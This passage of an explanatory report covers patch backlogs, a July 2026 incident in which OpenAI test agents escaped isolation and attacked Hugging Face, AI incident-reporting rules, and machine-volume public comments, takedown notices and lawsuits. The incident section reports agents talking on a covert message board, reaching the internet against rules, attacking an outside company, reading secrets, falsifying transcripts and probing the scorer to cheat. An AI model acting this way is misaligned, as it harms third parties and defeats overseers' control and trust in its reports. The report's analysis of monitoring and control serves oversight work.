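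The nine-day and 43-day figures are compatible if the longer one measures the time until an organisation has fixed its last affected machine, which seems likely. A company might patch half of its 100 laptops in nine days, then take another month to patch the rest because some had been left in drawers and had to be found.

Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated patching. Qualys sells products for automated patching, and his numbers do not fully support his conclusion. The number of cases that organisations patched before the flaw entered CISA's catalogue grew by 30% in the same year, so capacity can grow, although here it grew much more slowly than the workload.

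A deadline can change the order in which a team fixes flaws, but not how many it can fix in a day. Suppose an agency has 1,000 open flaws and fixes 20 a day. Fixing them all takes 50 days, so an urgent flaw waits about 25 days on average if the team works in random order. At one large agency that CISA examined, about 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. With those shares, the team in the example can fix its 10 urgent flaws on the first morning and then has 390 others to deal with before the next upgrade.

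This works only while urgent flaws are rare. The team can fix 60 flaws in three days, so it will miss deadlines if more than 6% of the 1,000 are urgent. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, told colleagues on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. One agency's figures are not enough to prove him wrong. AI could also raise the share of urgent flaws, because the deadline for fixing a flaw that gives total control of a public server drops from 14 days to three once attackers can automate the attack.

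Deadlines can indirectly add some capacity, because a manager who has to explain missed deadlines has a reason to approve overtime or hire someone. Project Zero's results suggest that large companies respond to this pressure. But a volunteer maintainer has no budget to increase. CISA's directive doesn't bind her, and an agency bound by it can't install a patch she hasn't written yet.

### When the finder can also fix

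The same models can help defenders, especially those who own the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox 150 browser and fixed the 271 that turned up. With an older Claude model, it had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes patches, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws in Project Glasswing.

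Anthropic sells the tool and doesn't say how serious those 2,100 flaws were, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But its explanation for the difference is convincing. A company that scans its own code can give the results to an employee who knows the program and has the authority to change it. It doesn't have to contact someone outside the company, wait for a reply and agree on a publication date.

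Firms like Mozilla may be better off in the long run. A program contains a limited number of old flaws, and developers who scan new code before release will add fewer. The present surge could then end after a few difficult years of fixing old flaws. This depends on developers finding flaws faster than they create them, which is uncertain now that AI also helps them write far more code.

Automating patches would save time, but somebody still has to check that they work. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. About 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by the time it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The trouble at Knight Capital also began with an update that nobody had checked properly.

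Testing a patch can take a day instead of weeks. An agency with 10,000 computers can install the patch on 100 of them, watch them for a day and then update the rest, well within a three-day deadline. If the patch is bad, 100 people lose a day's work instead of 10,000. Software can handle most of this, including stopping the installation if computers start to crash. A one-day test would still miss faults that only appear in unusual circumstances, such as an error in the month-end payroll run.

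## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the time it took to respond

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

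There were far too many agents for people to follow, but much of the delay in responding had ordinary causes. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts that nobody connected. New laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the deadlines are too long for those reports to help stop an attack like this one.

### The timeline

The main sources are a technical report by OpenAI and an outside study by METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

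| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
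| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

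At ten seconds per item, one person would need 194 hours, or almost five working weeks, to read the whole board. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details are uncertain. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's response. The dates of OpenAI's internal decisions therefore come almost entirely from its own account, which is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

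### How fast was the attack?

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July. That is an average of one action every 11 seconds, which a person could match for a few minutes and a small team for longer. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Even so, the attack was much slower than the price moves in financial markets that end before anyone can see them.

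The agents' advantage was that hundreds of them could work at once without sleeping. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of them. The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on a Saturday, so Hugging Face had until about 05:00 UTC on Sunday to prevent this. A company with security staff on duty all weekend could act within that time if somebody recognised the attack.

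### The warnings at OpenAI

The speed of the agents doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. Its staff first saw the improvised message board on 26 May, 46 days before the attack began.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hacking alerts are normal during a hacking test, so this advice is easier to criticise in hindsight. But the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and their use of a message board meant that the isolation had failed.

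The agents' activity overloaded the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how significant it was. Their on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. This is an ordinary organisational failure, in which decision-makers don't know what their colleagues have seen.

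Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough, because the attack came from agents that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. OpenAI would also have had to suspend similar tests until it understood how the agents were communicating. The best opportunity was probably 5 July, when OpenAI had proof of a serious break-in and had already shut down the service.

### Detecting and stopping the attack

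Hugging Face's failure to detect the attack sooner had more to do with the number of agents. In extracts from its reconstruction that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that most of the agents' attempts failed and that these failures hid the successful ones. Its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

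However, noze also reports that several of the company's security tools raised alerts, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their network access. That was almost 58 hours after they first obtained data from inside its production systems. Luck may have limited the damage before then, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not determine.

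Safety filters also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The commercial models' filters worked as designed, but they had no effect on the attackers, whose own filters OpenAI had turned off for the test.

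OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it played no part in stopping it. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents in later tests were attacking its own systems. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store.

OpenAI has since introduced stricter rules. Monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

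The rule also means that staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop one. This will cause some unnecessary interruptions, which seem acceptable in a company's internal tests. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem on the attack, similarly recommends in a summary for SANS, a security training institute, that companies decide in advance who may shut agents down.

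OpenAI claims that its new monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for, and METR did not assess the planned repairs. The people who received the alert of 27 June understood where the activity came from and still let the test run. Better detection will therefore help only if staff follow the new rule about pausing.

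OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, writing that AI agents had carried it out but that it didn't know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July instead, based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

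On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they solved the problem within a day of comparing it.

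The agents' speed had little to do with this delay either. OpenAI had found a takeover of one of its own services during a test of AI agents. Only 11 days later, Hugging Face published its description of an attack by such agents. OpenAI might have made the connection sooner if it had checked its own tests then, rather than asking only whether it was a victim.

A delay in attribution can be dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that blamed the wrong country in the few days before the attacker was identified could do more damage than the attack.

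Schneier also asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student, Robert Morris, released as an experiment and that spread out of control. A court convicted Morris under the same law.

The law generally requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, while OpenAI intended to keep its agents away from the internet. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nothing published so far suggests this. The exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents could matter, but its report does not include them, as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*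 (Forlini, 2026) points out.

The earlier warnings would be more useful in a civil case, where Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own, but laws that depend on a person's intention are still hard to apply when the agents chose the target themselves.

### Telling the victim and the authorities

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI's technical report does not mention notifying any authority, though OpenAI may still have done so.

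OpenAI was much slower after one of its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least 44 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of the access and 84 days after it happened.

The first of these delays suggests that monitoring was missing, and the second suggests a problem with how the company handled what it had found. A company may need a few days to confirm an incident and find the right official, but ten days is long for a first warning, which could have described what OpenAI knew and promised more details later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed the victim's help to cancel credentials, so it had a practical reason to call at once.

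### What the reporting deadlines require

Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets specific deadlines for them.

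| Rule | Time allowed | When the clock starts | Due date if it had started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 23 July |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | 25 July |

Some emergencies have shorter deadlines. SB 53 allows 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

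OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all three dates in the table but eight days after the attack had ended. A company could therefore meet every deadline without giving anyone a chance to intervene.

Faster discovery wouldn't have solved this problem. If OpenAI had noticed as soon as its agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's production systems, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired at 04:38 on 14 July, more than 14 hours after the agents' last recorded action. A regulator who heard earlier would still have had to phone OpenAI, which could switch the agents off, or Hugging Face, which could disconnect them.

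It is also doubtful that SB 53 covered the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI reports that the logs its monitors use were unaffected. A company could therefore reasonably argue that it had nothing to report. The EU code fits the attack better because it names cyberattacks, although it is less clear whether the code applies to a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

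The Medicare case involved an Australian health portal, but these rules require reports only to regulators in California, New York and the EU. If the same time limits had applied to telling Australia, OpenAI would have missed the three-day and five-day limits. It would have met the 15-day limit only if it had found out on 26 August or later.

### Why a report can wait for days

Reporting deadlines are meant to help regulators learn from an incident. A regulator can warn other companies, notice that several developers have the same problem, and question a company before memories fade and records disappear. Knowing that it would have to report an incident may also persuade a company to act on a warning like the one of 27 June.

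A few days' delay can make a report more accurate. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that the agents had been looking for solutions to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. A regulator who relied on the first account might have told other companies to hide their test solutions, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. A short early warning followed by a fuller report is therefore sensible, and the EU code does ask for later updates.

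All three rules share a weakness, which is that the clock starts only when the developer knows something. A company with poor monitoring discovers incidents later and so gets more time. In the Medicare case, the 44 or more days before OpenAI became aware would not have counted against any of these deadlines. Starting the clock when a company should have known would remove this advantage but lead to arguments about what it should have noticed. Requiring a minimum standard of monitoring would be easier to enforce.

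METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR has some interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to carry out these investigations. But its work at OpenAI shows why outsiders need broader access, since it could study what the agents did for six days but not why the company had let them continue.

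## Public comments, takedown notices and court filings in machine volume

The maintainers of cURL could close their reporting programme when AI-written reports of software flaws overwhelmed them. Government agencies, websites and courts can't turn submissions away so easily. US agencies must invite comments on most new regulations, websites that host other people's material have strong legal reasons to act on copyright complaints, and courts have to deal with every properly filed lawsuit.

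Until recently, the work of writing a comment, complaint or lawsuit kept the number of submissions manageable. Software has removed much of that work. The effect depends on what the institution must do with each submission. An agency can answer a million copies of the same comment with a single response. Large websites answered automated complaints with automated removals, which left users to deal with the errors. Courts must handle each case individually. In US federal courts, cases involving people without lawyers have risen by nearly 80%, but they do not yet take longer to finish. The clearest signs of overload come from an Australian employment tribunal.

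### Comments on new regulations

Before a US federal agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and let anyone comment on it. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, roughly those that make a point that could change the rule if correct. If the agency fails to answer a significant comment, a court can strike the rule down. The agency does not have to count the people on each side.

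Suppose an agency proposes a noise limit for delivery drones. It receives 50,000 copies of an e-mail opposing the limit and one letter from an engineer who points out that the proposed noise test gives wrong readings in wind. The agency can answer all the e-mails in one paragraph, but it may have to redesign the test because of the letter.

The best-known flood of comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the FCC received more than 22 million comments, and that New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by large broadband companies, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million, according to The Daily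 Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Fake comments came from both sides of the debate. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) explains that the broadband companies paid more than $4 million, about 50 cents per fake comment, to marketing firms hired to find real supporters of the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* names three of the marketing firms and puts the penalties and repaid profits at $4.4 million.

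Both sides of the net neutrality debate filed fake comments without needing a language model. The FCC voted for the repeal in December 2017, although Pennsylvania's attorney general had asked it not to go ahead because of the fake comments. The New York attorney general's report on them appeared in May 2021, almost three and a half years after the vote.

At ten seconds per comment, one person would need about 30 working years to read all 22 million. Software can make the task manageable by grouping comments that share most of their wording. In 2019, a student, Max Weiss, tested what happens when every comment is worded differently. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a program that wrote and submitted 1,001 comments about a proposed change to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. He stopped once his comments made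 up more than half of the total, and then withdrew them.

The website blocked one of the internet addresses Weiss used but accepted comments from the others, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). He also asked 108 people, all of whom had passed a test of their ability to spot text written by bots, to tell machine-written comments from human ones. They were right only 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Text generators have improved greatly since 2019, so people would probably do no better today.

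### Do the numbers matter?

Some legal scholars think fake comments do less harm than they seem to. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls the reaction to fake comments submitted to the FCC "over-wrought" and attributes it to a misunderstanding of the comment procedure's purpose. An agency is supposed to weigh reasons, so a million copies of a bad argument should have no more effect than one. Febrizio (2023) similarly thought ChatGPT was unlikely to cause new problems, given agencies' existing safeguards.

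The FCC's decision supports this view. Its commissioners voted three to two along party lines, and the majority had favoured repeal before any comments arrived. The 18 million fake comments, many of which opposed repeal, are unlikely to have changed the outcome.

But this reply works much better for copies than for original arguments. A program could write 1,000 comments, each making a different technical claim that is plausible but false. At 20 minutes per claim, an employee would need 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work, to check them all. An agency that skips them may miss a genuine point and lose in court. The danger is still hypothetical, because the known campaigns tried to appear to have popular support rather than to overwhelm an agency with arguments.

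The reply also assumes that officials ignore how many comments they receive. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which a spokesperson called an unusually high number, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. Most board members hold elected office in local government, so they have good reason to care how many people oppose a rule.

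The agency's staff confirmed that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by GovTech. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026). The denials show that some comments were false, but they don't establish how many were.

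A comment can be genuine even if AI wrote it. If a homeowner reads an AI draft, agrees with it and sends it, the agency learns something about her opinion. The harm comes from using people's names without their consent. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), another law review article, separates computer-generated from malattributed comments in its title, and investigators in California will have to do the same for each of CiviClick's comments.

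It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. Planning Magazine writes that they swayed it, and two votes the other way would have reversed the result. But Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported before the vote that a coalition including the gas company SoCalGas had already weakened and delayed the rules. That coalition might well have won without the e-mailed comments.

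State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate in March 2026, nine months after the vote, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). A simpler safeguard would be to e-mail all commenters and count only the comments they confirm. This would have caught some misuse of real people's names, but a program with its own e-mail accounts could confirm its own comments.

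### Copyright notices

A website that hosts users' uploads may be liable when they infringe copyright. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the website if it promptly removes material after a proper notice from the copyright owner. The owner must identify the work and the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the user objects, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Search engines get similar protection for removing links.

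Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The Rise of Robo Notice*, explain that Congress wanted takedown notices to be a cheap and fairly fast alternative to a lawsuit. In 1998, somebody had to find each copy and write to the website about it, so the number of notices stayed small. Copyright owners later began using programs to find copies and send notices automatically. Google's search engine received fewer than 100 removal requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. The 2014 total is about 11 requests a second. If a person needed a minute to check each one, Google would have needed roughly 2,900 full-time employees to check them all.

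*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most thorough study of takedown notices. It draws on interviews with website operators and copyright owners and on samples of notices. One sample came from more than 108 million requests, most of them automated, sent to Google's web search over six months. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material targeted for removal did not match the work named in the notice. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests were plainly mistaken.

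The validity of nearly 30% of the requests was open to some question. This is not an error rate, because a notice that describes a song badly may still point to an illegal copy. The study also could not establish how many of the doubtful requests Google had refused.

People made mistakes too. WILMap, a Stanford project on websites' legal liability, notes that Google's image search received only 33,409 notices in the same six months, mostly from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of the sampled image notices were questionable, though one sender was responsible for many of them. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that mistakes in automated notices were mostly misidentified works, while small senders often had no valid copyright claim. Some of these senders were actually complaining about a trademark or their privacy.

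A well-designed program can therefore make fewer errors per notice than an inexperienced person and still cause far more harm. Even if all 33,409 image notices had been wrong, the clearly mistaken automated requests would have outnumbered them by more than 130 to one.

### How websites answered

Some of the largest websites began to process notices automatically, which leaves little room for human judgement. A few also introduced filters that compare uploads with a database of copyrighted works, so that nobody has to send a notice. Smaller companies often couldn't afford such systems, and automated notices overwhelmed their legal teams.

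Many websites still have employees check notices from new senders because they believe these notices contain more errors, according to Mondaq's *A Report on Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. The image search results suggest they are right. But employees therefore spend their time on a few thousand notices from small senders, while millions from large senders get little or no human review.

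Websites also have a reason to remove material when in doubt. If a website ignores a valid notice, it can lose its legal protection and owe up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Removing a lawful video usually costs the website almost nothing.

Automation works worst in contested cases. A program can recognise 20 seconds of a film in a critic's video, but deciding whether the critic may use them is much harder. US law allows some copying as fair use, depending on its purpose, the amount copied and the effect on sales. If the website removes the video first, the critic has to argue her case while it is offline. Even if she wins under section 512, a review of a new film may be unavailable for the two weeks when most people would have watched it.

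YouTube's figures for Content ID, a private filter that operates alongside section 512, give some idea of how often users object. YouTube reported more than 700 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes. The undisputed claims were probably more accurate, because people are more likely to object when they have a strong case. But some users may also give up because they don't know the law or fear losing their accounts. The effort of objecting now limits how many users do so, even though effort no longer limits how many complaints copyright owners send.

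### Lawsuits without lawyers

A court has to do much more with a submission than an agency or a website does. A clerk records it, the other side usually has to answer it, and a judge has to read it and rule on it. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man who filed a handwritten lawsuit in federal court. The court dismissed it in less than a month. Three months later he sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and added 50 more documents. The court dismissed this case too, but only after someone had read and recorded every document.

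Two studies measured how common such lawsuits have become. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year, including some written by lawyers.

| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints flagged as AI text |
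|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year on average | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The case figures are for US government fiscal years, which start in October, and the detector's figures are for calendar years. In early 2026, the detector flagged 18% of complaints. The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs and was concentrated in cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. Cases that need specialist knowledge, such as patent disputes, hardly changed.

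*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports nearly the same increase in a separate analysis of 2.8 million cases. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about three percentage points a year afterwards.

### Is AI the cause?

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, which left no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes. Household debt has grown since 2021, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. In 2025, the federal government also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves.

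The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People sued over debts are defendants, and federal cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share of self-represented cases had already risen by three percentage points in 2024.

The response also criticises the AI detector as unreliable and untested on legal text. However, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so it rarely mistakes legal prose for AI writing. It is more likely to miss AI text that a person has rewritten.

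Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that detected AI text can't account for all the growth in lawsuits by self-represented plaintiffs. These lawsuits rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 a quarter, so roughly 35% of the recent ones are additional. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the vocabulary and sentence patterns of civil rights complaints and others based on federal statutes. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with strong signs was 14 points higher than before ChatGPT. Many people may have used a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, which would leave no trace in the text, and other causes may also have contributed. AI is probably the main cause, but its exact share is unknown.

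### More cases, but longer waits?

More lawsuits do not necessarily overload a court. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Total civil filings had grown by only 14%, because most people who sue still have lawyers. By the queue formula, that increase can still lengthen waits sharply in a court already close to its capacity, so federal courts seem to have had some slack.

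They may also be coping in ways that the figures don't show, such as working longer hours or reading less carefully. By spring 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries (recorded steps such as requests, replies and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Part of the increase came from more cases, and part from a 38% rise in entries per case. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, so lawyers are probably using AI to write more as well.

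The other side in a lawsuit pays for much of this extra work. In Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, lawyers said some clients' bills had grown from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands because every AI-written request needs an answer. These accounts describe individual cases, so they don't show how common such bills are.

Evidence of overload is stronger at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that handles unfair dismissal and other workplace disputes. It received a little over 30,000 cases a year until 2023 and 44,075 in the year to June 2025, according to Dynamic Business. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims* reported another 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year. At that pace, the full year's total would be about 52,800, over 70% more than three years earlier.

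According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause. He described a case in which a chatbot took less than ten minutes to help write a claim based on a partly invented story and suggest that it might bring in $15,000 to $40,000. A chatbot that suggests such sums gives people a reason to file as well as saving them the work of writing.

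In its May 2026 *General Manager statement* (2026), the Fair Work Commission acknowledged that these pressures were directly affecting its ability to resolve disputes on time, but it also listed budget limits among the causes. The commission was supposed to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). With 75% more work and 11% less money, it would have about half as much to spend on each case. Most of that reduction would come from the extra cases, since the budget cut alone would reduce spending per case by only 11%.

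Other tribunals may face similar growth. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* mentions New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority.

### Invented citations

The most famous mistakes in AI-written filings are citations of court decisions that don't exist. *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, a Hindustan Times article by researchers who keep a worldwide database of problems with AI in court, reports 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal noticed such errors or other misuse of AI. People without lawyers were responsible in 81% of those cases.

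These counts are poor evidence of overload. All 295 cases equal less than 1% of what the Fair Work Commission alone receives in a year. The total can also rise simply because judges have learned to check citations. But it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and the time spent checking citations that turned out to be real.

If a judge's assistant needs five minutes to look up a case, a document with 40 citations takes more than three hours to check, regardless of how many are real. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with strong signs of AI had a median of six citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. Courts can no longer rely on a long list of citations as a sign that somebody has done some legal research, as they could before AI.

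### Claims that cost used to suppress

An increase in lawsuits can also be a good thing. Many people with valid claims never sued because they couldn't afford a lawyer or write a complaint themselves. The Georgetown response objects to calling these people a burden when they are using the only help they can afford. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, wrote that AI offers "great promise" for access to justice.

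In Vermont, court cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants whose applications for permanent residence or citizenship had been stuck for a long time. They asked the court to order the immigration service to make a decision. Online guides recommended drafting the request with a free chatbot and filing it in Vermont because the court there had a reputation for speed.

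If the service decides an application soon after the applicant sues, she can drop the case, and it is not counted as a win. Success rates based on judgments can therefore miss much of what people gain from suing. But the service has limited staff, so some applicants who sue may simply move ahead of others who have waited just as long.

The evidence from other lawsuits is less encouraging. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61% of completed cases in which the initial complaint was flagged for signs of AI use, and 54% of comparable unflagged cases. Flagged cases also ended earlier. Plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 of 333 in the others, too few wins to tell whether AI helped or hurt. People with weak cases may be more likely to rely on AI, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made any case worse.

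Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, the ability to produce a complaint, from access to a remedy. Levy, one of the two researchers who studied the 4.5 million cases, made a similar point in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, calling wins by self-represented people extremely rare. But even at a low success rate, more people succeed if enough sue. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 per quarter before AI to more than 900 by spring 2025, while the number that judges dismissed rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The courts handled about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

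Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the settlements were worth. Some probably gave people money they were owed. In others, the defendant may have paid a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill. A dismissed case may also matter to the person who brought it, because it gave her a chance to be heard.

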